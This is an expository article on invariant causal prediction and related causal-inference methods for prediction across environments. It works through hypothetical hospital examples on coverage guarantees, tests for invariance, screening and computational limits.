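# Invariant causal prediction and anchor regression: what their guarantees assume and why deep networks do not inherit them

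## Causal models and predictions that hold across environments

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) and anchor regression are statistical methods for predicting a variable from data that come from several settings, such as hospitals, laboratories, countries or years. Ordinary regression pools such data and ignores where each observation came from, whereas these methods use the differences between settings. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposed ICP, which looks for predictors whose relation to the target is the same in every setting and treats them as candidate causes. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that fits a linear rule, giving up some average accuracy in return for smaller errors when conditions shift. Machine-learning researchers have since tried to apply the idea to features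 that a neural network learns, most prominently with invariant risk minimization (IRM). All of this work builds on an older observation that the way a variable responds to its direct causes tends to stay the same when other parts of the system change, while other statistical relations often do not.

### Environments, structural causal models and interventions

An environment is a setting in which one joint distribution generated all the data. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2020) gives two examples: data from ten countries, with each observation labeled by country, and economic data divided into blocks of consecutive time points. People who use a prediction rule usually also care about environments outside the data, such as the remaining countries of the world or next year's economy. A guarantee has to cover this larger set, and the training data alone cannot determine which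 environments belong to it.

A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. Consider an invented model of hospital patients, in which X₁ is exposure to a pollutant, the target Y is lung inflammation, and X₂ is the level of a blood marker that inflammation raises:

X₁ = U

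Y = X₁ + V

X₂ = Y + W

The noise terms U, V and W are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ is the only parent of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Each equation assigns the value of its right side to the variable on its left. The last line can be rearranged algebraically into Y = X₂ − W, but a drug that lowered the marker directly would not help the lungs.

An intervention is an outside change to the equation or the noise of one or more variables. Peters and colleagues work with two main kinds. A do-intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, which cuts it off from its causes. A noise intervention keeps the equation but rescales or shifts the noise. A noise intervention that adds an amount to a variable is called a shift intervention, and the change passes on through the other equations. In the model, these kinds of interventions create new environments.

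Suppose an analyst has data from hospital A, where the model holds as written, and wants to predict inflammation at three other hospitals. Exposure varies more in hospital B's region (U has variance 4), hospital C uses a noisier assay for the marker (W has variance 9), and hospital D's assay reads 4 units too high. By default, the analyst would use ordinary least squares (OLS), the linear fit with the smallest average squared error. In hospital A, OLS on both predictors gives Y ≈ 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂. The causal rule, Y ≈ X₁, instead uses the coefficients from Y's own equation, so it gives the marker no weight.

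| Hospital | Slope of Y on X₁ alone | Slope of Y on X₂ alone | Squared error of causal rule | Squared error of OLS rule from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: baseline | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B: exposure varies more | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C: noisier assay | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 2.5 |
| D: assay reads 4 too high | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 4.5 |

The slope on X₁ does not change, because it comes from Y's equation alone and none of the interventions changed that equation. The slope on X₂ is Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(W)), so it depends on how much exposure varies in the population and how precise the assay is. In hospital D the slope on X₂ happens to stay the same, but the intercept falls by 2.67.

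Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear structural causal models without feedback loops, the parents of Y form an invariant set, meaning that the distribution of Y given those predictors is the same in every environment. This requires that nobody intervenes on Y itself and that the noise in Y's equation is independent of Y's direct and indirect causes. The result follows because Y's equation and its noise distribution, which together determine the conditional distribution, are assumed to be the same in each environment. Indirect causes do not have this property in general. If exposure acted on the lungs only through some intermediate substance, an intervention on that substance would change the relation between exposure and inflammation.

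### Hidden confounders and instruments

The proviso about independent noise excludes the common situation of a hidden confounder H, an unmeasured variable that influences both the predictors and the target. Let H be poor housing, which raises exposure and also harms the lungs by other routes, and let I be wind direction, which raises exposure for some patients and lowers it for others. The first two equations become X₁ = I + H and Y = X₁ + H + V, where I, H and V each have variance 1. The causal coefficient is still 1, but OLS of Y on X₁ now gives 1 + 1/(Var(I) + 1), which is 1.5. Patients with high exposure tend to live in poor housing, so the coefficient on exposure includes some of the harm that housing does by other routes. In a region where the wind varies more, with Var(I) = 4, the slope would be 1.2, so even the regression on the true parent changes between environments when there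 is a hidden confounder.

Instrumental variables are the classical remedy for hidden confounding. An instrument affects X, affects Y only through X, and is independent of the hidden confounders. There must be at least as many instruments as predictors. The example is constructed so that wind direction meets these conditions. In a real study, the analyst can use the data to check whether wind direction affects exposure, but mostly has to argue that it doesn't affect the lungs in any other way.

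Two-stage least squares (2SLS) is the standard linear estimator that uses instruments. The first stage regresses X on the instrument, and the fitted values contain only the part of X that the instrument produced. The second stage regresses Y on those fitted values. In the example, the fitted exposure is I, and substitution gives Y = I + 2H + V. Since I is independent of H and V, the second regression has slope 1, the causal coefficient.

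### Causal coefficients minimize worst-case risk

Hospitals C and D suggest a way to describe causal coefficients without mentioning causes at all. For a stated set of distributions, the worst-case risk of a coefficient vector b is the largest expected squared error that the rule X·b has on any member of the set. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that a rule built on an invariant set minimizes this risk. Their Theorem 1 has three assumptions:

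- Some set of predictors S is invariant across the training environments.
- Given S, the target is a linear function of the predictors in S plus noise that is independent of them and has the same distribution everywhere.
- The same conditional distribution holds in the test environment.

Under these assumptions, and a technical condition on the existence of densities, the regression of Y on the predictors in S, with zero coefficients on all other predictors, has the smallest worst-case risk over every distribution that shares the conditional distribution of Y given S. The result depends most on the third assumption. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call it strong and note that it cannot be tested on the training data, but they doubt that anyone could prove a nontrivial result about unseen environments without something like it. The causal parents of Y can serve as S if the environments arise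 from interventions on variables other than Y and the noise terms are independent.

The proof compares the invariant rule with an arbitrary rival. For any test distribution in the class, the class also contains a second one in which the predictors outside S keep their own distribution but are independent of everything else. Those predictors are useless under the second distribution, so the best possible rule there is the conditional mean of Y given S. The rival's error on the second distribution is therefore at least as large as the invariant rule's error on the original, so the rival's worst case is no better than the invariant rule's.

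For linear causal models a more direct argument gives a stronger conclusion. Let b* be the vector of causal coefficients, with zeros for predictors that are not parents of Y, and let b be any other vector. The two differ in some coordinate j. Now intervene on all the predictors at once, setting X_j to a value c and the others to 0. The target becomes b*_j·c plus noise, the rule predicts b_j·c, and the expected squared error is

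(b*_j − b_j)²·c² + Var(noise).

The error grows without limit as c grows, but the causal coefficients b* have error Var(noise) under every such intervention. They are therefore the only coefficients with finite worst-case risk. In the hospital example, setting exposure to 0 and the marker to 10 gives the OLS rule an error of 26, while the causal rule's error stays at 1.

This argument does not need the noise in Y's equation to be independent of the predictors in the training data, so it also covers hidden variables that affect both Y and its parents, which the assumptions of Theorem 1 rule out. Rothenhäusler and colleagues accordingly state the characterization for linear causal models in general, citing Theorem 1. The argument does need the class to contain interventions of every size on every predictor, and these must leave the rest of Y's equation, including H, unchanged. Both conditions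 matter in the wind-and-housing model. If nobody intervenes on exposure, the OLS slope of 1.5 has squared error 1.5 against 2 for the causal coefficient, so there is no reason to prefer the causal coefficient. And a rule that gets the effect of exposure exactly right can still be more fragile when an unmeasured variable changes. If poor housing becomes more common, so that H shifts by h, the error of the causal rule rises by h² and that of the OLS rule by only h²/4.

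This kind of robustness can increase error on the training distribution. OLS minimizes that error by definition, so the causal coefficients can at best match it, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that the gap can be large. In hospital A, the causal rule has twice the error of OLS because it ignores the marker's information about V. If an assay reads c units too high, the OLS rule has error 0.5 + c²/4, which stays below the causal rule's error until c passes about 1.4. Using the marker is therefore better for anyone confident that assays will never drift that far. Anchor regression grew out of this trade-off, as a way to protect against shifts of limited size.

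An invariant rule can also be better on average, not just in the worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a model much like the hospital one, in which the strength of the path from Y to its effect varies at random between environments. If that strength averages zero, OLS on the pooled training data does no better than the invariant rule on average over new environments, however little the strength varies. If the average is not zero, the invariant rule is guaranteed to do better only once the variation is large enough. The hospital example fits this second case if the marker equation becomes X₂ = kY + W, where k has mean 1 and variance s² across hospitals. The OLS coefficients from hospital A then have an average error of 0.5 + s²/2, which exceeds the causal rule's error of 1 when s² exceeds 1.

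### From autonomy to invariance as evidence

Economists studied this problem before statisticians did. In the 1940s, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo asked what the coefficients in a system of economic equations mean, given that they generally differ from regression slopes. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, reconstructs his 1943 answer. To predict consumption if a government held national income at a fixed level, Haavelmo added a government spending term to the income equation, with spending adjusting to keep income fixed, and left the equations for consumption and investment unchanged. In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified the operation by deleting the manipulated variable's equation, and this later became the do-operator of modern causal inference.

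The procedure works only if the other equations stay the same. In 1944 Haavelmo called this property autonomy, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch, and illustrated it with a car. On a flat, dry road, a driver can measure a relation between throttle position and top speed that is precise enough to drive by. This relation fails as soon as the road or some part of the engine changes, but the underlying laws of friction and thermodynamics continue to hold. John Aldrich's 1989 history of the concept traces it from Frisch through Haavelmo into econometrics, where people now more often call it structural invariance. Judea Pearl calls much the same requirement modularity, meaning that one equation in the model can be replaced without changing the others.

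Pearl describes a 1992 dispute over how to read these coefficients. The economist Arthur Goldberger took a structural coefficient to describe what happens to Y if someone fixes x, and the statistician Nanny Wermuth objected that it does not match the expected value of Y given an observed x. In the housing example, the first reading gives 1 and the second gives 1.5, and both are correct answers to different questions. Robert Lucas made a deeper criticism in 1976, when he blamed the failures of large macroeconomic models on equations that changed when policy changed. Pearl replies that a policy with side effects is a different intervention, and that the analyst must include those side effects in the query. This is logically fair, but it helps only an analyst who knows the side effects, and someone who receives data from a new hospital rarely does.

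In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) used autonomy to explain which prediction problems in machine learning transfer. They assume that the mechanism producing an effect from its cause contains no information about the distribution of the cause, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. If X causes Y, the distribution of Y given X stays the same when the distribution of inputs changes. If Y causes X, the distribution of X given Y stays the same instead, and by Bayes' rule the distribution of Y given X changes whenever the frequencies of Y change. Handwriting recognition is their example of the second case, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. They caution that even when X causes Y, a rule fitted to finite data may be accurate only where the training inputs were dense, so an unchanged mechanism does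 not guarantee accurate predictions on new inputs. The linear assumption in Theorem 1 removes this difficulty because a linear function that is correct in one region is correct everywhere.

In all of this work, researchers start from a known or assumed causal structure and infer that certain relations will be invariant. Haavelmo thought that finding autonomous relations took factual knowledge of the economy, which mathematics could not supply. Peters and colleagues reversed the inference. They take data from several environments, test which sets of predictors have a stable relation with the target, and use that stability as evidence about what causes the target. Bühlmann writes that this reverse inference had not received attention before their work, and suggests that the reason may be that invariance is much easier to detect in large modern datasets.

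The reverse inference, from invariance to causes, is harder because a set of predictors that includes non-causes can also be invariant. If the analyst has data only from hospitals A and B, which differ in how much exposure varies, then exposure alone is an invariant set, and so is exposure together with the marker. The coefficients (0.5, 0.5) and the residual variance of 0.5 are the same in both hospitals, so the analyst could not detect the problem with the assays in C and D from these data. With identical environments and Gaussian data, every set of predictors passes. To handle this ambiguity, ICP returns only the variables common to all the sets it accepts, which for hospitals A and B leaves exposure.

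## Testing which predictors are invariant

With the true distributions in hospitals A and B, an analyst could list the invariant sets and find the predictors common to all of them. In practice the analyst has only samples of patients, so ICP tests every set of predictors for invariance. Ten predictors give 1,024 sets, and with that many tests some will almost certainly give the wrong answer. Peters and colleagues nevertheless prove in a few lines that the probability of the output including a false cause is at most a level the analyst chooses in advance.

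### The hypothesis and the procedure

The null hypothesis for a set S is that one linear equation for Y holds in every environment. More exactly, there is a coefficient vector b, with zeros for all predictors outside S, and a noise distribution F such that in each environment

Y = X·b + ε,

where ε follows F and is independent of the predictors in S. An intercept, left out here, must also be the same everywhere. The analyst does not have to search for b. If the noise is independent of the predictors, OLS recovers b, so S can be invariant only if the regression of Y on the predictors in S has the same coefficients in every environment. The residuals must also have the same distribution everywhere and be independent of those predictors.

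Given a test of this hypothesis, the procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a level α, such as 5%, and test every subset of the p predictors at that level, including the empty set and the full set.
2. Return the intersection of all the sets that the test did not reject.
3. For each of those sets, compute a confidence region for its OLS coefficients from the pooled data, with coverage 1 − α. The union of these regions is the confidence region for the causal coefficients.

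Accepting a set means only that the test did not reject it. For the empty set, the hypothesis is that Y itself has the same distribution in every environment. ICP outputs the intersection of all accepted sets, so if the test accepts the empty set, the output is empty. With a single environment, the hypothesis for the empty set is trivially true, so ICP makes no causal claims.

The hospital example shows how the steps work together. As before, Y = X₁ + V and X₂ = Y + W, where the noise terms V and W each have variance 1, and exposure X₁ has variance 1 in hospital A and 4 in hospital B. The table adds a new hospital E, which matches A except that its noisier assay gives W a variance of 4. All values assume an unlimited sample.

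| Set | OLS coefficients in A | in B | in E | Residual variance in A | in B | in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | none | none | none | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| {X₁} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {X₂} | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| {X₁, X₂} | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

With data from A and B alone, the empty set fails because Y has variance 2 in one hospital and 5 in the other. The set {X₂} fails because its slope rises from 2/3 to 5/6. The other two sets pass, and their intersection is {X₁}.

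Adding hospital E leaves this output unchanged, but the test now rejects {X₁, X₂}. An analyst who picked the accepted set with the smallest error in A and B would have chosen {X₁, X₂}, with coefficients (0.5, 0.5) and squared error 0.5. In hospital E, the residual of that rule is 0.5V − 0.5W, which has variance 0.25 + 0.25·4 = 1.25, while the rule based on exposure alone still has error 1.

Data from hospital E also narrow the range of possible coefficients. With 1,000 patients each from A and B and α = 5%, the accepted set {X₁} gives an interval for the exposure coefficient of about 0.97 to 1.03, and {X₁, X₂} gives about 0.47 to 0.53. The union contains both intervals for exposure, and for the marker it consists of zero and a short interval around 0.5. The data from A and B thus establish that exposure matters, but not whether its coefficient is near 1 or near 0.5. Once data from E rule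 out {X₁, X₂}, only the interval around 1 remains for exposure.

### Two tests for a single set

Peters and colleagues propose two tests. Method I adapts a test that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960 for comparing the coefficients of two regressions. For a set S and an environment e, the analyst fits OLS to the data from all other environments and uses the fit to predict Y in e. Let D be the vector of the nₑ prediction errors. If S is invariant and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², then D has mean zero and covariance matrix σ²Σ, where

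Σ = I + Xₑ(X₋ₑᵀX₋ₑ)⁻¹Xₑᵀ.

Here Xₑ holds the values of the predictors in S for the patients in e, with a column of ones for the intercept, and X₋ₑ holds the same for everyone else. The identity matrix I accounts for the noise in the new observations, and the second term accounts for the error in the estimated coefficients. The test statistic is

DᵀΣ⁻¹D / (nₑσ̂²),

where σ̂² is the residual variance of the fit outside e. Under the null hypothesis it has an F distribution with nₑ and n₋ₑ − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom. The analyst repeats the test with each environment in the role of e and rejects S if any p-value falls below α divided by the number of environments.

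The statistic grows when the old coefficients predict badly in the new environment. For {X₂}, the rule fitted in hospital A has squared error 0.67 in A and 1 in B. Method I assumes Gaussian noise, though Peters and colleagues suggest using rank tests instead when the noise is not Gaussian. Method I also inverts a matrix with one row per observation in e, which is slow in large samples, so they recommend using a random subsample of a few hundred observations.

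Method II is faster because it fits only one regression for each set of predictors, on the pooled data. It then compares the residuals inside each environment with those outside it, using a t-test for equal means and an F-test for equal variances. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a p-value by the number of comparisons, accounts for testing several environments. The p-value for the set is twice the smaller of the two tests' corrected p-values. It is approximate because the method treats the estimated coefficients as exact. The same approach extends to logistic regression, where the analyst can compare the mean residuals.

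Method II can miss differences in slope. When A and B contribute equally many patients, the pooled slope of Y on X₂ is 7/9, and the residual variances are 0.70 in A and 0.85 in B, a modest contrast for two hospitals whose own slopes differ by a quarter. The difference is clearer in the correlation between these residuals and the marker, which is about −0.23 in A and 0.15 in B because the pooled line is too steep for A and too flat for B. According to R Documentation's *Invariant Causal Prediction*, the software package by Peters and colleagues tests by default for shifts in the mean and variance of the residuals, and a setting called "correlation" adds a test for correlation between predictors and residuals within each environment. A Python package, causalicp, offers only Method II.

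Both methods check less than the full hypothesis because they compare only coefficients and residual variances, not the whole residual distribution. Suppose exposure had the same variance in hospitals A and B but a differently shaped distribution in B, such as one with most patients at one of two extremes. The distribution of Y would then differ between the hospitals, but the empty set would still satisfy every condition that either method checks. A truly invariant set also satisfies these weaker conditions, so checking only them causes no extra rejections of such a set, but it does lead the methods to accept more sets that are not invariant.

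### The coverage theorem

Let S* be a set that satisfies the null hypothesis, and let b* be its coefficient vector. Under the conditions given earlier for linear models, the parents of Y are such a set. Assume that the test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, and that the confidence region for the coefficients of S* misses b* with probability at most α. The coverage theorem, which is Theorem 1 in the paper by Peters and colleagues, then gives two guarantees:

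P(output ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

P(b* lies in the union of the confidence regions) ≥ 1 − 2α

For the first, suppose the test accepts S*. The output is the intersection of all accepted sets, so every variable in it belongs to S*. The test accepts S* with probability at least 1 − α, so the output lies inside S* with at least that probability.

For the second guarantee, if the test accepts S* and the confidence region for S* contains b*, then the union includes that region and so contains b*. The union can miss b* only if the test rejects S* or the region misses b*. Each event has probability at most α, so the probability that at least one occurs is at most 2α, even if the events are dependent. The analyst may compute the region from pooled data because the distribution of Y given the predictors in S* is the same in every environment, even though the distribution of the predictors is not.

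The argument uses only one of the 2^p tests, the test of S*. If that test accepts S*, a wrong decision about any other set cannot put a false cause into the output. Wrongly accepting another set can only remove variables from the intersection, and wrongly rejecting an invariant one can only add variables that belong to S*. The analyst does not know which set is S*, so the test must be valid for every set.

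With hospitals A and B, ICP falsely reports the marker if the test rejects both the empty set and {X₁} but accepts {X₂}, {X₁, X₂} or both. With hospital E in the data and large samples, wrongly rejecting {X₁} would usually leave no accepted sets. Peters and colleagues return the empty set in that case. Li and Goeman (2024), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, prefer to return all the predictors, because no accepted set gives a reason to exclude any of them. The theorem holds either way, since the test can reject every set only if it rejects S*. Under either convention, the rejection of every set is a warning that the assumptions may be wrong. According to R Documentation, the package reports the whole model as rejected if no set reaches a minimum p-value, by default the larger of 0.01 and α.

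### No correction for the number of sets

An analyst who runs 1,024 tests at the 5% level normally has to correct for multiple testing. If all the hypotheses were true, about 51 of the tests would reject by chance, and a Bonferroni correction would lower each test's level to about 0.00005. ICP needs no such correction, and Li and Goeman show why by rewriting the method as one test per variable. Their p-value for the hypothesis that a variable is not in S* is the largest p-value among all the sets that omit the variable. ICP returns exactly the variables for which this value is at most α, given their convention for the case where every set fails.

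Suppose the tests on the hospital data gave these invented p-values: 0.001 for the empty set, 0.40 for {X₁}, 0.03 for {X₂} and 0.55 for {X₁, X₂}. The p-value for each predictor is the largest among the sets that omit it. Exposure (X₁) is missing from the empty set and {X₂}, so its p-value is 0.03. The marker (X₂) is missing from the empty set and {X₁}, so its p-value is 0.40. At α = 5%, ICP returns exposure. At α = 1%, it returns nothing, because {X₂} also passes and has no predictor in common with {X₁}.

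S* is one of the sets that omit any given non-causal variable, so the variable's p-value is at least as large as the p-value of S* and can fall to α or below only if the p-value of S* does. Every false discovery therefore requires the rejection of S*, which has probability at most α. The probability of making any false discovery is thus at most α however many variables there are, whereas in most families of tests different errors can occur in different samples and their probabilities add up.

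A method that combined the accepted sets differently would lose this property. Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, take the union of the minimal invariant sets, meaning those that stop being invariant when any member is removed. In the true distribution, this union contains only direct and indirect causes of Y, often more of them than ICP finds. With real data, however, one wrongly accepted set can add a non-cause to the union. Unlike ICP's guarantee, theirs therefore holds only in large samples, needs a test that eventually rejects the relevant non-invariant sets, and requires dividing α by the number of sets.

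Methods I and II both adjust for the number of environments, but other kinds of repeated testing still need a correction. An analyst who tries several ways of grouping the data into environments has to adjust α for that too, and so does one who runs ICP for many targets and wants a guarantee about all of them together. Peters and colleagues applied ICP to data on yeast in which other researchers had deleted single genes and measured the activity of all the rest. They looked for causes of the activity of thousands of genes, and divided their α of 1% by 1,479, the number of deleted genes.

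### Weak tests cost discoveries

Coverage alone is easy to achieve. A test that never rejects anything would accept the empty set every time, so ICP would return no variables and never be wrong. ICP finds a cause only if the test rejects every set that omits it.

In the hospital example, those sets are the empty set and {X₂}. If the test wrongly accepts {X₂}, the accepted sets include both {X₁} and {X₂}, which have no member in common, so the output is empty. The analyst loses a true discovery but makes no false claim. Wrongly accepting {X₁, X₂} after hospital E joins the data loses no discovery, because that set contains exposure.

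How often this happens depends on the sample size. Suppose we have 100 patients from each of hospitals A and B, with α = 5%. Because of the doubling in Method II, the F-test rejects a set only if its p-value is below 2.5%. By a standard approximation, it rejects the empty set about 99% of the time, since the variances of 2 and 5 are far apart. It rejects {X₂} only about 10% of the time, because the residual variances of 0.70 and 0.85 are close. ICP therefore usually returns nothing, even though exposure is a cause and varies much more in one hospital than in the other. With 1,000 patients per hospital, the test rejects {X₂} nearly 80% of the time, and with 2,000, about 98%.

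This problem gets worse as non-causes become better substitutes for causes and as more sets of predictors can stand in for a parent. Li and Goeman simulated data with ten predictors, eight of which were parents of the target, in eleven environments of 50 observations each. With their weakest interventions and α = 5%, ICP found an average of 1.37 of the eight parents.

Peters and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with 100 simulated scenarios and 1,000 datasets for each. Each scenario had 5 to 40 variables and two environments, with 100 to 500 observations per environment. Using Method I at the 95% level, ICP kept the rate of false selections at about 5% or below. The competing methods, which included ordinary regression and several procedures that estimate a whole causal graph, reached error rates of 40% or more in some scenarios. But LiNGAM, which relies on non-Gaussian noise to tell causes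 from effects, had the highest rate of recovering the exact set of parents in 54 scenarios, compared with 23 for ICP. LiNGAM provides no bound on the probability of a false selection, so the better choice depends on how serious a false selection would be for the analyst.

The analyst's choice of environments also affects power. Merging hospitals gives larger samples without harming coverage, because a relation that is the same in each hospital is also the same in the mixture. But merging A with B removes the only contrast from which exposure could be identified as a cause. An analyst with a single dataset can split it by a variable that is neither Y nor an effect of Y. In a study of whether American pupils earned a bachelor's degree, Peters and colleagues split the sample by distance to the nearest four-year college. Splitting hospital patients by high and low marker readings would be a mistake.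 Patients with high readings tend to have worse inflammation at any given level of exposure, so {X₁} would fail the test even though the equation relating inflammation to exposure is the same for everyone.

### The cost of testing every set

A set of p predictors has 2^p subsets, which is about a million for twenty predictors and a billion for thirty. In simulations with four to nine variables, *sHAIL-Causal* (2026) found that each added variable roughly doubled the running time of the exhaustive search, as expected from the number of subsets.

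The search can stop as soon as the accepted sets have no variable in common, because the output is then empty. Peters and colleagues therefore recommend testing the empty set first, then single predictors, then larger sets. If the test accepts the empty set, no other set needs testing. In the hospital example, accepting {X₁} and {X₂} would make a test of {X₁, X₂} unnecessary. When ICP does find something, the analyst can skip only the sets that contain the whole current intersection, since accepting them would change nothing, and at least half of all sets remain. Stopping early also affects the confidence intervals for the coefficients. If the search ends before it reaches S*, the union of confidence regions may not include the one for S*, and according to the R documentation, the package's intervals then lose their coverage for any value other than zero.

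Another option is to assume that Y has at most s parents and to test only sets up to that size. The number of sets then grows like p^s, which is manageable for small s. But if Y has more than s parents, the search never tests the full set of parents, which is the set the theorem depends on.

The most common solution is to screen the predictors first. The analyst regresses Y on all of them in the pooled data, using a method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, such as the Lasso, and then runs ICP on the predictors with nonzero coefficients. If the screening keeps all of S* with probability at least 1 − α, the output lies inside S* with probability at least 1 − 2α. This is because the output can be wrong only if the screening drops a member of S* or the test rejects S*, and each has probability at most α. The test of S* gives the same result with or without screening, so the analyst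 can use the same data for both steps. By the same argument, the guarantee for the coefficients falls to 1 − 3α.

The condition on the screening is an assumption that can fail when an effect of Y predicts Y very well. Suppose the marker assay were almost perfect, so that W had variance 0.01. In the regression on both predictors, exposure would have a coefficient of about 0.01, and the Lasso could easily drop it. ICP would test only the empty set and {X₂}. The empty set fails as before. The slope on X₂ is 0.995 in hospital A and 0.998 in hospital B, and the residual variances are just as close, so {X₂} passes in any realistic sample. ICP would report the marker as a cause of inflammation. Without the screening, {X₁} would have passed too, and the output would have been empty.

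Screening that works as intended can even help ICP find parents of Y. Mogensen and colleagues consider the Markov boundary of Y, which consists of its parents, its direct effects and the other parents of those effects. If the analyst knew this boundary and the true distributions, running ICP on the boundary alone would find at least as many parents as running it on all predictors. In some models, it would find parents where the full search returns nothing. The restriction removes sets that could otherwise substitute for the parents.

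Published applications screen heavily. In the yeast study of 6,170 genes, Peters and colleagues used boosting to choose ten candidates for each target, then tested only sets of up to three genes, which reduced the number of sets from 1,024 to 176. Their procedure returned eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check against held-out deletion experiments. Six were correct by their criterion, compared with about 9% for random guessing. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) also ran ICP on gene data after a Lasso had picked ten candidates from 6,169, and the Lasso took most of the running time. The R package screens automatically when there are more than eight predictors, or more than ten according to another line of its manual, and keeps at most eight. A user who wants the original 1 − α guarantee has to switch this off.

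A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty in general. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of predictors has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two environments, which is a simpler question than the one ICP answers. This holds even for linear models with all variances and covariances known exactly. NP-hard problems have no known algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof concerns the worst case, so some methods may still be fast on data with helpful structure. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026), for example, replaces the enumeration of sets with optimization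 problems for each predictor that compute how close to invariant a set without that predictor can be.

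## How to read an ICP result

ICP returns a list of predictors, returns an empty list, or rejects every set. The coverage theorem limits how often the list contains a false cause. It gives no information about causes missing from the list, and it applies to the parents of Y only if they are an invariant set. To interpret a result, the analyst therefore has to ask which causes ICP could have detected from the available environments, and what it would have returned if an assumption were false.

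### Lists, empty lists and rejections

ICP may miss many causes even when every predictor it returns is a true cause. In their study of American pupils, Peters and colleagues tested 8,192 sets of predictors and accepted 1,565 of them. Only two predictors had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero. A higher achievement-test score raised the probability of a bachelor's degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. The interval for family income contained zero, but this is not evidence that income has no effect, because ICP omits a cause if it accepts any set without it. The result also depends on the assumption that distance to the nearest college, which defined the two environments, has no direct influence on getting a degree.

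An empty list means that the accepted sets have no predictor in common. The p-value of the empty set helps explain why. If the empty set passed, the test found no difference in the distribution of Y between environments, so there was no contrast from which to identify a cause. If the empty set failed, at least one predictor is a cause of Y, unless the test made an error or an assumption is false, but the data don't determine which one.

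If ICP rejects every set, that suggests an assumption is false. An analyst who sees an empty output without the p-values cannot tell this case from a lack of contrast.

### Environments that reveal every parent

Peters and colleagues give conditions under which ICP would find all the parents of Y with unlimited data. Their Theorem 2 covers linear structural causal models with Gaussian noise and no hidden variables, in which one environment has no interventions. Any one of the following is enough:

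- For each predictor, some environment fixes that predictor alone at a value other than its usual mean.
- For each predictor, some environment changes the noise of that predictor alone, either by rescaling it so that its variance changes or by adding a shift.
- A single environment changes the noise of all predictors at once, and each predictor's noise changes by its own random factor or shift, drawn independently from a continuous distribution.

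Simultaneous changes suit experiments that nobody can aim precisely, such as gene deletions that disturb other genes as well.

The proof for fixed values shows why separate interventions work. Suppose a set passes although it omits a parent. Its residual is then the noise in Y plus a weighted sum of predictors, where each weight is a causal coefficient minus a regression coefficient. At least one weight is not zero. Let X_j be a predictor with a non-zero weight that does not cause any of the others with non-zero weights. In the environment that fixes X_j alone, the other predictors in the sum keep their distributions, so the mean of the residual shifts by the weight of X_j times the difference between its fixed value and its old mean. This changes the residual's distribution, which contradicts the assumption that the set passes.

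The fixed value must differ from the usual mean because otherwise effects can cancel. Let Y = P + Q + V and Q = −P + R, where P and R have mean 0 and the same distribution. Without interventions, Y = R + V. Fixing P at 0 also gives Y = R + V, and fixing Q at 0 gives Y = P + V. The distribution of Y is the same in all three environments, so the empty set passes and ICP returns no parents, even though each parent had its own intervention.

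Outside such special cases, one intervention on the right variable can be enough. Theorem 3 concerns a youngest parent of Y, one that does not cause any other parent, directly or indirectly. If every other parent directly causes the youngest parent, and a second environment intervenes on the youngest parent alone, ICP finds all the parents for almost every choice of the model's coefficients and variances.

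As an example, let X₃ be traffic near a patient's home, which raises exposure and also harms the lungs by another route:

X₁ = X₃ + U

Y = X₁ + X₃ + V

X₃, U and V each have variance 1, and exposure is the youngest parent of Y. Suppose that in a second hospital U has variance 4 and nothing else changes. The variance of Y rises from 6 to 9, so the empty set fails. The slope on exposure alone falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and the residual variance given traffic alone rises from 2 to 5, so those sets fail too. Only the set with both predictors passes, and ICP returns both. An intervention on an effect of Y could only have ruled out that effect as a parent.

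### When more data cannot help

Now suppose traffic harms the lungs only through exposure, so that Y = X₁ + V. Hospital F is the baseline, traffic varies more in hospital G (X₃ has variance 4), and exposure varies more in hospital K for reasons other than traffic (U has variance 4).

| Set | F: baseline | G: traffic varies more | K: exposure varies more for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | variance 3 | variance 6 | variance 6 |
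| {X₁} | slope 1, residual variance 1 | slope 1, residual variance 1 | slope 1, residual variance 1 |
| {X₃} | slope 1, residual variance 2 | slope 1, residual variance 2 | slope 1, residual variance 5 |
| {X₁, X₃} | slopes 1 and 0, residual variance 1 | slopes 1 and 0, residual variance 1 | slopes 1 and 0, residual variance 1 |

With data from F and G, the empty set fails and the other three sets pass. ICP returns the empty set because {X₁} and {X₃} have no member in common. Even a million patients would not change this, although exposure is the only parent of Y and its variance rises from 2 to 5. Traffic predicts inflammation equally well in both hospitals because the step from traffic to exposure is the same in both. Adding data from K would make {X₃} fail, and ICP would then return exposure.

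The analyst can still conclude, with at least 95% confidence, that exposure, traffic or both are parents of inflammation. Every accepted set includes at least one of these two variables, and the true causal set S* is among the accepted sets with probability at least 95%.

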